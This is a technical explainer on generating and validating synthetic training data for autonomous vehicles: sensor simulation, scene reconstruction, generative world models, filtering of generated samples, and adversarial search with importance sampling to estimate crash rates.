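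Developers can adjust a simulator's parameters automatically to match real data. They render a batch of images, measure how much it differs from real photographs, change the parameters, and keep the changes that reduce the difference. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, did this for a model of lens and sensor effects. His measure was based on the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if they were piles of soil. The adjustments improved a network's performance across real and simulated images by more than 7%. The same approach can adjust the contents of a scene, such as the number of cars, but it then reproduces any gaps in the real photographs. If those contain no wheelchair users, matching them more closely will not add any to the simulated scenes.

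### Lidar, radar and medical scans

A lidar simulator sends out virtual laser beams and calculates where they hit. The distance R follows from the time t that light takes to return, R = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. For a surface larger than the beam,

returned power is proportional to reflectivity × cos(angle) × exp(−2βR) / R²

Here the angle is between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and β describes how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light. If the returned power is too low, the simulator leaves out the point, as a real sensor would. The simulator should also model the sensor's movement. On a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a lidar that takes a tenth of a second to rotate moves 3 metres during each rotation, so a simulator that freezes the scene will place points incorrectly unless it corrects for this movement.

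Radar is harder to simulate. The power returned from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal. Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and many surfaces that scatter light in all directions reflect radar like a mirror. Signals can bounce off a guardrail and make a car appear where there is none. Echoes from different parts of one vehicle can also strengthen or cancel each other, depending on differences in distance of a millimetre or two. A three-dimensional model that looks perfect in a camera image may therefore be too crude for radar.

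Medical simulators use the physics of the scanner. In computed tomography (CT), which builds up an image from X-rays taken at many angles, the number of X-ray photons that reach the detector is roughly

N = N₀ × exp(−(μ₁d₁ + μ₂d₂ + …))

where N₀ is the number sent, d is the thickness of each tissue and μ is how strongly it absorbs X-rays. Developers can add a tumour to a digital model of a patient by changing μ in one region, then calculate the new measurements and reconstruct the scan from them. The noise depends on the photon count. It is about 1% for 10,000 photons and 2% for 2,500, so a simulation can also show how the scan would look at a quarter of the dose. Such a label has the same limitation as that of the hidden child. It gives the tumour's exact position, even if the tumour is too faint for any radiologist to see.

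### Adding objects and weather to real recordings

Augmentation starts with a real recording, so developers simulate only what they change. The simplest method is to cut out an object and paste it into another photograph. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) did this with household objects. It let pasted objects overlap up to an intersection over union of 0.75 and kept at least a quarter of each object's box inside the picture. *Learning to Train with Synthetic Humans* (2019) added computer-generated people to 15,956 photographs of real ones, an average of four per picture, and made five versions of each photograph. It kept the original labels, even for body parts that an added person covered.

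Objects pasted into an image may have edges that are too sharp or noise that differs from the rest of the image, and a network can learn to detect these flaws instead of the objects. To prevent this, *An Annotation Saved is an Annotation Earned* (2019) generated the objects, the background and anything in front of them in the same way, then added noise and blur to the whole image. Developers can't use a real photograph as the background with this method. When they add a pedestrian to data from a car with several sensors, they also have to add a shadow to the camera image and points to the lidar data, and delete the lidar points behind the pedestrian.

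Fog is easier to add, because a standard formula describes its effect on each pixel:

new colour = t × old colour + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = exp(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object in that pixel and β is the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so it would keep only 5% of its strength if the fog affects laser light as much as visible light. The formula needs a distance for every pixel, and it leaves out some effects of real fog, such as halos around headlights and droplets on the lens. It does let developers express artificial fog in metres of visibility.

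### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Since about 2020, researchers have developed ways to turn a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene that a virtual camera can view from new positions. A neural radiance field is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and gives the colour and density there. To produce a pixel, the renderer adds up the network's outputs along the line of sight. Gaussian splatting, which is faster, represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends those that overlap a pixel, from front to back:

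pixel colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

where c is a blob's colour and α its opacity at that pixel. A training procedure adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

Many systems, such as *Real2Sim* (2026), store each moving vehicle separately from the background so developers can move, remove or replace it. These systems can also render new types of data. For example, *EVolSplat4D* (2026) produces distances and motion for each pixel. These labels are only as accurate as the reconstruction, whereas labels from a fully simulated world are exact for that world.

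NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim uses scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim renders new sensor images at every step from the simulated car's current position, so a driving network's actions affect its later inputs. *OPTED* (2026) used 1,669 of these scenes to train driving networks and another 441 to test them. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, collecting data in AlpaSim and training on it took about 36 GPU-hours. The other vehicles in those runs repeated their recorded movements, so a vehicle behind may hit the simulated car if it brakes where the real one did not. The network could then learn to avoid braking.

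Researchers have extended reconstruction to other sensors and cheaper recordings. *URL-Sim* (2026) reconstructs scenes with moving objects to simulate lidar, and *Dash2Sim* (2026) starts from ordinary dashcam videos, though a forward-facing camera misses much of the scene. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded drive in CARLA and can give the driving network either CARLA's own images or images made by Gaussian splatting.

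### Why quality falls away from the recorded path

A single drive shows each surface from only a few directions. If a simulated car changes lanes, its camera may need to show the side of a parked van that nobody filmed. Many arrangements of blobs match the recording equally well but look different from the new camera position.

Reconstructing a scene from a recorded drive is harder when the scene changes over time. *Towards Physically Consistent 4D Scene Reconstruction for Closed-loop Autonomous Driving Simulation* (Tan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the colour of a surface as F(d, t), where d is the viewing direction and t is the time. On a single drive, the car's path fixes the viewing direction at each moment, d = γ(t), so the recording contains only F(γ(t), t). If the rear lights of another car look brighter as the camera approaches, its driver may have braked, or the lights may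 be brighter from that angle. Both explanations fit the recording, but they predict different images from the next lane.

Tan and colleagues show that if a model's description of change over time is flexible enough, it can account for everything seen along the recorded path, so the effect of viewing direction cannot be determined. They therefore fit the effect of direction first, then fit a smoothly changing effect of time to what is left. This gives a sensible guess but adds no information about the missing views, whereas footage from several cars filming the same street at once would add some.

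Most tests miss the problem because they use views close to the recorded ones. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2024) instead uses places that cars had filmed from different lanes, directions or cameras. It scores images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by 10 decibels for each tenfold increase in mean squared error per pixel.

| New view | Gaussian splatting, near the recorded views | Gaussian splatting, new view | With a diffusion model, new view |
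|---|---|---|---|
| Different lane | 21.4 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| Camera facing sideways | 25.8 | 19.5 | 23.3 |
| Different route through a junction | 21.2 | 15.0 | 14.3 |

In a different lane, the squared error is about three times as large. Some of this increase may come from changes in lighting or parked cars, because the test images came from another drive. But the scores fell by at least as much for sideways cameras, which recorded on the same drive as the others. The last column shows a method that also uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to guess what unseen areas look like. Han and colleagues conclude that such guesses do not fundamentally solve the problem. This is true for lanes and junctions, but the method helped considerably when the camera only turned.

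These errors can change how a car drives. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) took nine reconstructed scenes and made one vehicle in each cut in, approach head-on or stand still facing the simulated car. A driving network avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs when the vehicles were built only from the recorded views, and in 34 of 54 when each vehicle was replaced with a complete model generated from a single recorded image. The network and the vehicles' planned movements were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the vehicles looked. The study doesn't show that 34 is the right number, because nobody ran the same encounters with real cars, and the generator had to invent the sides of each vehicle that the camera never saw.

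Reconstruction is most reliable close to the recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) uses reconstructed scenes as a reference for judging another simulator because the simulated cars stay near that path. *EVolSplat4D* tested sideways shifts of 1 and 3 metres, and the fast version of its method lost background quality at 3 metres, less than the width of many traffic lanes. Developers who train on reconstructed scenes should measure how far the car can move from the recorded path before the images degrade, and discard runs that go further.

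## How do generative models and world models make training data?

Generative models learn what scenes usually look like from large collections of real images or videos, then produce new ones. Reconstruction, by contrast, works only near what a camera recorded, and a conventional simulator contains only what somebody built. A generative model can turn a summer street into a snowy one without anyone modelling the snow, but developers are less certain of what the result contains.

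### From noise to an image

Most current systems are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in small steps. Many earlier systems were generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both.

To train a diffusion model, developers mix real pictures with random noise. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, describe a driving model from the British company Wayve that uses the mixture

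mixture = τ × picture + (1 − τ) × noise

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean picture). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the picture minus the noise, which is the direction from one to the other. Suppose a single value is 0.8 in the picture and −0.4 in the noise. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is −0.1 and the correct prediction is 1.2. Moving the remaining three-quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, which gives 0.8 again.

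To make a new picture, developers start from pure noise, let the network predict a direction, move a small step that way and repeat. GAIA-2 takes 50 steps. At first the noise is compatible with almost any picture, so the prediction points towards an average of many pictures. Each step narrows the possibilities, and fine details appear last.

Developers can also start from a partly noised real video instead of pure noise. Russell and colleagues add some noise to a real video, change the requested weather or time of day, and have the model remove the noise. With little noise, the street and its vehicles remain, while more noise lets the model change them more.

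### Asking for particular content

A diffusion model can follow instructions if its training pictures come with descriptions, such as captions, maps that give the class of every pixel, or drawings of the road with boxes around the vehicles. The descriptions help the network predict the pictures, so it learns to use them. Developers can later supply their own descriptions to specify the pictures they want.

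Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, used this method at NVIDIA to make labelled driving videos. They drew the lanes, signs and vehicle boxes from a recorded drive as the car's camera would see them. An extra branch of the network feeds this drawing into a video model whose weights stay fixed. A language model rewrites the caption to describe rain, snow, fog or another time of day, without changing the layout. Each recorded clip yields seven variants, all labelled with the original's lanes and boxes.

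A simulator computes the image and the label from the same scene. With a generative model, the label comes from the developers' prompt, and the image may not match it. If they ask for a child beside a parked van at dusk, the model may instead produce a litter bin or an empty patch of shadow, and the image will still be labelled "child".

The model may also add objects that nobody requested. Russell and colleagues left out some of the vehicle boxes during training so that the model could work with any number of them. The training data therefore contained many vehicles without boxes, and a request for three cars could produce five. The two extra cars would have no labels and would count as background.

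Developers can strengthen a request with a technique called guidance. The model predicts a direction once with the request and once without it, and the usual formula exaggerates the difference:

direction = prediction without request + g × (prediction with request − prediction without request)

When g is 1, this is the prediction made with the request. Russell and colleagues normally use no guidance, but they use a scale of 2 to 20 for rare cases and unusual arrangements of vehicles. This suggests that the model follows requests least reliably in the situations developers most need to synthesise.

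### Predicting a drive

A world model generates the future of a scene from a starting point and a car's actions. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, turned video, text and actions into a sequence of discrete symbols and trained a network to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. GAIA-2 uses continuous numbers and works in four steps:

1. **Encode.** A network compresses past video by a factor of 384. Each block of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames becomes 64 numbers, so a distant pedestrian 20 pixels tall may fit inside one block.
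2. **Condition.** Developers specify the car's speed and steering. They can add boxes for other road users, the weather, the country, the types of lane and the positions of the cameras.
3. **Predict.** The model starts with noise in place of the future blocks and removes it, using the past blocks and the conditions.
4. **Decode.** Another network converts the new blocks into video for up to five cameras.

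To generate a longer drive, the model repeatedly continues from its own output, so errors can build up. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* measured this with a score that compares the statistics of generated and real videos, where lower is better. Over 20 seconds, the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. An earlier version of the model deteriorated faster, from 109.3 to 409.2.

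Some world models also generate lidar data. Ren and colleagues convert each scan into an image with one row for each of the sensor's 128 beams and one column for each horizontal direction, where each pixel value is a distance. A diffusion model can then generate scans from a road layout or camera images, much as it would generate pictures. When the researchers asked for rain, the example scans had more missing points. This is realistic because wet surfaces return less light, but the examples can't establish that the right points were missing.

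Other vehicles are harder to predict than scenery. Wang Liang of Baidu points out in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) that if these vehicles only repeat their recorded movements, the test data become invalid once the simulated car does something new. Instead, a separate traffic model can move the vehicles, or the world model can predict their movements.

Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) took the last approach at NVIDIA in *BirdDreams*. Their model generates the camera video together with a simple view of the road from above, in which vehicles rarely hide each other and a given number of pixels always represents the same distance. At every step, the model uses each video to help generate the other. They also mention a newer Wayve model, GAIA-4, in which other vehicles can react to the car while the rest of the scene follows a recording.

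### What developers have measured

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can use it to change the car's actions, the road layout, the behaviour of other road users, the weather and the time of day. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same scene.

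| Model | What developers can specify | Output | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-2 | Speed and steering, boxes, weather, road features, text | Video from up to five cameras | Realism, motion, overlap with the requested boxes |
| Cosmos-Drive | Road layout, boxes, lidar depth, text | Video from up to six cameras, lidar | Performance of networks trained on the output |
| OmniDreams | First image, road layout, boxes, driving actions, text | Video from one or several cameras | Realism, geometric consistency, detection of vehicles and lanes |
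| BirdDreams | First image, the car's path, optional road layout | Front-camera video and top view | Realism, accuracy of the path, human judgements |
| Waymo World Model | Driving actions, layout, other road users, text | Camera and lidar data | None in the announcement |

The Waymo post has many example videos, but as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out, it has no benchmark results or independent evaluations. For instance, Waymo claims that its model stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one, where reconstruction breaks down. This is plausible, because a generative model can fill in what the camera missed, but the post gives no figures to support it.

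The measurements for BirdDreams show that a model may also fail to follow driving actions exactly. Seo and colleagues gave the model a recorded path and reconstructed the path the car appeared to follow in the generated video. On one dataset the two were 3.83 metres apart on average, compared with 5.88 metres for a similar model without the top view. The smaller error is still more than the width of many lanes, though some of it may be distance along the road and some may come from the reconstruction. A developer who trains a driving network on such a video should therefore not assume that the steering label matches the pictures.

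Seo and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos in which the car departed from its recorded path. Both models received the road layout but had to predict the other vehicles. In 375 comparisons, people found BirdDreams' vehicles more realistic 57% of the time and the other model's 24% of the time. They reported impossible motion, such as vehicles vanishing or passing through objects, in 9% of comparisons for BirdDreams and 27% for the other model.

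These figures understate the faults, because people could report them only in the video they judged less realistic. That video was BirdDreams in 24% of comparisons, and people reported a missing reaction to another vehicle in 11% of comparisons, nearly half of those cases. For the other model, the figures were 57% and 19%, or a third of cases. The top view therefore seems to have helped more with impossible motion than with reactions. Participants judged what looked realistic, which may differ from what real drivers would have done.

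### Checking and selecting the output

The labels specify what the model was meant to generate, so developers have to check that the images match them. The most direct method is to run a separate detector on the generated images and compare its results with the labels. Russell and colleagues did this for 1,024 generated samples by measuring the overlap between the requested boxes and the areas that another network assigned to each class. The overlap improved during training, but it could not reach 100% even with a perfect model, because a box around a pedestrian also contains background.

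Horn and Janssen tried an early version of this idea on traffic signs in *Automated Selection of High-Quality Synthetic Images for Data-Driven Machine Learning* (2021). They started with 215,000 images that an adversarial network had helped to make by replacing one sign with another. Some signs were at the wrong angle, had the wrong symbol or did not fit their surroundings. The researchers ranked the images by four scores. The best of these scores came from a classifier trained on real signs. They ran it repeatedly on each image with some of its neurons switched off at random, and counted how often it predicted the requested sign.

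They then removed the lowest-ranked images in each class and tested the resulting classifiers on 6,315 real pictures. A neural network trained on the best 5% of the images was as accurate as one trained on all of them, while a simpler classifier needed the best 40%. A score based on the adversarial network's estimate of how real an image was proved less useful. In this experiment, at least, whether the sign was recognisable mattered more than whether the picture was realistic.

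However, a detector can only confirm objects it recognises. Suppose a model generates 1,000 images of wheelchair users after dark and gets 900 of them right. If the detector finds only 20% of real wheelchair users in the dark, and wrongly reports a wheelchair user in 5% of the failed images, it will approve 180 good images and 5 bad ones. The approved set is 97% correct, but the filter has discarded 720 good images, probably including those the network could have learned most from. Removing outliers has a similar drawback, because a rare but correct image may also look unlike the rest. Developers should therefore have people check at least some of the rejected images.

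Other checks test for inconsistency over time. When a camera moves through a stationary scene, each point should fall on a particular line in the next frame, so developers can measure how far points are from their lines. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports this error for three versions of the model, along with the score of a separate vehicle detector.

| Version | Vehicle detection (higher is better) | Geometric error (lower is better) |
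|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole clip at once | 0.378 | 1.83 |
| Generates frames in order, many steps | 0.221 | 1.87 |
| Generates frames in order, few steps | 0.400 | 1.90 |

The detection scores differ widely, but the geometric errors are nearly the same, and the version with the best detection score has the largest geometric error. A street can be geometrically consistent even when a pedestrian is missing from it, so developers need to check both detection and geometry.

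Ren and colleagues used a vision-language model to check their videos for disappearing objects, distorted shapes and similar faults, and discarded 3% of them. The model's instructions did not include the requested layout, so it could detect a pedestrian who vanished halfway through a video but not one who was missing from the start. The low rejection rate could mean that the videos were good or that the filter was too lenient. Having people check a random sample of the accepted videos would help show which.

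Even a correct sample is of little use if the dataset already has plenty like it. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, worked out how much synthetic data to add for a linear model, which is much simpler than a neural network. Take one feature that matters for the task and a fixed amount of real data, and let s be the share of the information about that feature that comes from synthetic samples. If real and synthetic labels have the same random noise, the benefit of the synthetic samples is proportional to

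σ²s − η²s²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and η² measures the systematic error in the synthetic labels. If η² is twice σ², the benefit is greatest when a quarter of the information is synthetic. Above one half, the synthetic data do more harm than good.

Ba and colleagues turned this into a selection method. It uses a small set of labelled real samples to estimate whether training on each synthetic sample would help. From those that pass, it chooses samples that add information missing from both the dataset and the samples already chosen. The method outperformed competing methods at selecting synthetic solutions to train a language model in school mathematics. Ba and colleagues do not claim that it is suitable for safety-critical systems. A developer who wanted to use it for perception would need real samples of the rare conditions, and these are often missing.

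### Events that no fleet has recorded

Waymo argues that most simulation models in the industry learn only from their company's own driving, whereas Genie 3 learned from an extremely large and varied collection of videos. This lets engineers explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet", such as a tornado, an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Ren and colleagues likewise rely on broad pre-training to supply rare situations. The argument has some force, because events that are new to the fleet may not be new to the model. For example, many people have filmed elephants, even if Waymo's cars have never encountered one.

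The main objection is that a plausible picture of an event is not evidence of how the event unfolds. Videos can teach a model what an elephant looks like, which may be enough to train a network to detect a large animal on the road. A network that decides how to drive also has to predict what the elephant will do as the car approaches. In a flood, it has to account for how deep the water is and how that depth affects the car, and a video may show neither. Waymo also transfers what the model learned from flat video to its own lidar, but if its fleet has never scanned an elephant, it has no recording of its own to compare with the generated data.

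Waymo's post partly supports this objection. Waymo says that converted dashcam videos have the "highest degree of realism and factuality" because they come from actual footage, which implies that scenes generated entirely from text are less factual.

Ba and colleagues prove a related result for their linear model. If the real training data contain no information about a feature, synthetic labels cannot be used to tell a true pattern from a systematic error of the generator. Suppose the real recordings include no flooded roads, and every generated car slows down gently in 30 centimetres of water. Cars may behave like this, or the generator may be wrong, and settling the question would take labelled real data from floods rather than another million generated videos. Developers could reply that the pre-training videos are real data and contain some floods. The question is then how much can be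 learned from those videos about what matters for driving, and the answer probably differs between the look of an animal and the grip of a tyre.

World models still make mistakes in much more ordinary scenes. In one of Seo and colleagues' comparisons, the model without a top view made a red car appear to switch sides relative to oncoming traffic. OmniDreams reports that adding an unusual object to the first image often led to visual faults and inconsistent motion, because the layout had no matching box. After retraining with some boxes removed, the model made such objects move plausibly in the paper's examples. A conventional simulator can also get motion wrong, but an engineer can look up the friction it assumes for a wet road, whereas a world model has no such value to inspect.

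Being able to generate an event also does not guarantee that a car can handle it. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car failed to stop at a flooded stretch of road, two months after the company published its generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo may not have trained the car on such scenes, or the scenes may have lacked whatever the car needed to learn. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question how much photorealistic generation improves a car's planning and how much it merely provides more data.

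Developers could test the claim about unseen events by, for example, removing all snow from both the pre-training videos and the driving data, then asking the model for snow. They could compare the results with real recordings of snowy roads, including how far cars slide when they brake. Russell and colleagues kept whole geographical areas out of GAIA-2's training data for validation, which tests the model on new places but not on new kinds of event. There would be few recordings of tornadoes to compare with, so a good result on snow would be only indirect evidence that the model can generate tornadoes realistically.

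## How are rare and dangerous situations generated?

Developers may want to generate situations that are rare, hazardous or handled wrongly by the current network, and these aims are easy to confuse. A horse-drawn carriage parked at the kerb is rare but poses little danger, while a car cutting in closely on a busy motorway is hazardous but common. A stop sign beside a hedge is neither rare nor unusually dangerous, but a particular network may miss it.

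Developers need different information depending on which situations they want to generate. To generate rare situations in the right proportions, they need to know how often those situations occur in real traffic. To generate hazardous ones, they need to know how crashes happen. To find situations where the network fails, they have to run the network, and the results go out of date when they retrain it.

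### Crash records and expert knowledge

Records of crashes and near-crashes show what is hazardous for human drivers. Yildiz and colleagues took their list of conflicts from a US driving study that collected data from cars fitted with recording equipment. In one type of conflict, a driver swerves to avoid an object on the road and hits another vehicle travelling in the same direction. Developers can recreate this situation in a simulator and vary the speed, the gap between the vehicles and the position of the object. Ten values of each give 1,000 versions. Adver-City, a dataset that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports in the CARLA simulator and adds glare and heavy fog.

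Records of human drivers' crashes may leave out the crashes typical of automated cars, such as those caused by mistaking a sign for an advertisement. Experts can fill some of these gaps by writing scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. Other engineers can read and repeat a written scenario, but it covers only what its author thought of. Some developers therefore use written scenarios as a starting point for an automatic search. *ScenePilot* (2026) trains hostile traffic on ten predefined routes for each basic scenario and keeps the ten most dangerous runs on each route.

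### Searching for the most likely failure

An automatic search runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a crash and changes the movements of the other road users. It keeps the changes that brought the car closer to a crash and repeats the process until the car crashes. Engineers call this falsification, because a single crash disproves the claim that the system always avoids them. Failing to find a crash does not prove that none is possible.

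A search can also find crashes that are of little use. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid it, and it is very unlikely. Their method therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure. At each time step t it chooses a disturbance xₜ. For a car, this could be sensor noise, another vehicle's braking or a pedestrian's movement, according to *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023). The method looks for the sequence that maximises

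p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the sequence ends in a failure

where p is the probability of each disturbance given the state s of the simulation. Suppose an oncoming driver swerves with a probability of one in a million. The car also crashes if its sensors miss a pedestrian three times in a row, and each miss has an independent probability of 1 in 20. The probability of three misses is 1 in 8,000, so the method prefers that path, which also gives the developers a weakness they can fix.

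Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. At each step the program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. At the end it receives a large reward for a failure or, if there was none, a penalty equal to the distance by which the vehicles missed each other, so it can tell which harmless runs came closer to a crash. One version needs to control only the simulator's random numbers, so it works on software whose internal state is hidden. The researchers used the method to look for near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the results to its developers.

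Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit applies only to individual failure paths. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others that are half as likely would together have a probability of 0.5%. The search may also settle on a path that is not the most likely.

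*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in practice, the method tends to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same types of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures. Lee and colleagues also have a version that tests two systems in parallel and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. They designed it to compare a system with a baseline, such as its previous version, but it also helps to exclude unavoidable crashes, because the other system avoided the crash.

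### Steering a traffic model towards conflict

Developers can also start with a network that has learned from recorded traffic to predict several paths a vehicle might take. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a system called ADV-0 that steers such a model towards paths that are both plausible and difficult for the tested car:

new probability of a path is proportional to P(path) × exp(−J / τ)

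P is the probability of the path in ordinary traffic, and J is the score the car would earn for safety, progress and comfort. The temperature τ controls how strongly the system favours difficult paths. Suppose another vehicle merges gently 99% of the time, giving the car a score of 50, and cuts in sharply 1% of the time, giving it a score of 40. With τ = 5, the sharp cut-in occurs about 7% of the time. With τ = 2, it occurs 60% of the time, and with τ = 1, it occurs almost always.

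Because the score covers more than collisions, ADV-0 also finds failures such as a car stalling at a junction. It keeps updating the traffic model as the car's driving network improves, so the generated traffic targets the network's current weaknesses.

### Recovering the true failure rate

As with a selected test set, developers have to reweight the results when a simulator deliberately stages dangerous events. Importance sampling gives each run its own weight:

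w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × [w(x₁)f(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)f(xₙ)]

Here p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic, q(x) is its probability in the simulator, n is the number of runs, and f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose another vehicle runs a red light in front of the car on 1 trip in 10,000, and the simulator stages this on 1 trip in 10. Each staged event has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If the car fails in 50 of 10,000 simulated trips, all with the staged event, the estimate is

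50 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.000005, or 5 failures per million trips

With ordinary sampling, developers would expect 0.05 failures in 10,000 trips, and would need about 10 million trips to see 50.

This estimate is precise only for failures that involve the red light. Each of the roughly 9,000 other trips has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate from 5 to 116 per million. If none of them fails, developers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on such trips is below about 1 in 3,000.

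The simulator must also be able to produce every situation in which the car could fail. Suppose simulated trips give an estimate of 5 failures per million, but the simulator cannot produce flooded roads, which cause another 20 failures per million. The true rate is 25 per million, and running more simulations would narrow the estimate's margin of error without bringing it closer to 25.

An error in the assumed real-world frequency of the event changes the estimated failure rate in direct proportion. If vehicles actually run red lights on 1 trip in 2,000, the weight should be 0.005 and the estimate 25 failures per million trips. Developers have to get this frequency from real traffic, because the simulated runs contain no information about it.

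Long scenes cause another problem, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its decisions. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to sample around the most likely dangerous situations, with enough starting points to cover every separate group of them.

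### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan keep the importance weights under control by changing very few decisions. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) uses simulated traffic based on recorded driving. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre. All the other vehicles behave as they would in ordinary traffic.

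It is hard to train such a network because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments and joins up the rest, so the network learns only from decisions that could have affected the outcome of a run. In an experiment where the network tried to cause crashes, this removed 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. For the test traffic, the researchers instead rewarded the network for making the weighted estimate of the crash rate more precise.

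They counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
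| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The evidence is strongest for the 400-metre test, where the researchers also ran about 234 million simulations in ordinary traffic. The crash rate in those simulations was 1.58 in 10 million. In the trained traffic, 0.32% of runs ended in a crash, and after weighting, this rate matched the ordinary-traffic rate within the precision of the experiment.

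For the real-vehicle test, Feng and colleagues drove a Lincoln MKZ with the open-source driving software Autoware on two test tracks. A simulator followed the car's position and surrounded it with virtual vehicles, so collisions with them caused no damage. The comparison figure of 25 million track tests must be a calculation, because nobody could drive that many. With only 156 tests, the researchers could easily miss a type of crash that has a large weight but seldom occurs in the trained traffic, which would make the calculated margin of error too small. Virtual vehicles don't reflect light or radar, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the car's sensors would detect real ones. The researchers varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not, for instance, the weather.

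### Does training on failures make driving safer?

Feng and colleagues left training the car itself to future work, and several research groups have since taken it up. The main worry is that a network trained on too many crashes will become overcautious. Suppose a successful merge earns 10 points, a crash loses 100 and waiting earns nothing. If 1 merge in 1,000 leads to a crash, merging earns 9.89 points on average. If the training traffic makes 1 merge in 5 end in an unavoidable crash, merging loses 12 points on average, so the network learns to wait.

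Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Attacks to Curricula* that if every action leads to a crash, every action earns about the same penalty, so the network cannot learn which one is better. They cite work by Feng and others that found that this kind of training harms driving in normal traffic. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) also warns that optimising scenarios for collisions or failures may bias training towards worst cases.

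Mei and colleagues trained a driving network on 382 traffic scenes from Waymo recordings and tested it on 98 others, each nine seconds long. They compared ordinary replays, attacks from an existing method that does not check whether the car can avoid them, and attacks they had made avoidable. Their full method also chooses the scenes in which it predicts the current network will fail.

| Training | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Crashes in hostile traffic | Route completed in ordinary traffic |
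|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| Unrestricted attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Avoidable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Avoidable attacks, full method | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

The network crashed less and completed more of its route, whereas an overcautious network would crash less but complete less. This happened even though the full method is set to use a new attack in 90% of training runs from the halfway point onwards. The benefit of making attacks avoidable is less certain. In ordinary traffic it reduced crashes by 1.2 percentage points, or about one of the 98 test scenes, and results varied by more than that when training was repeated.

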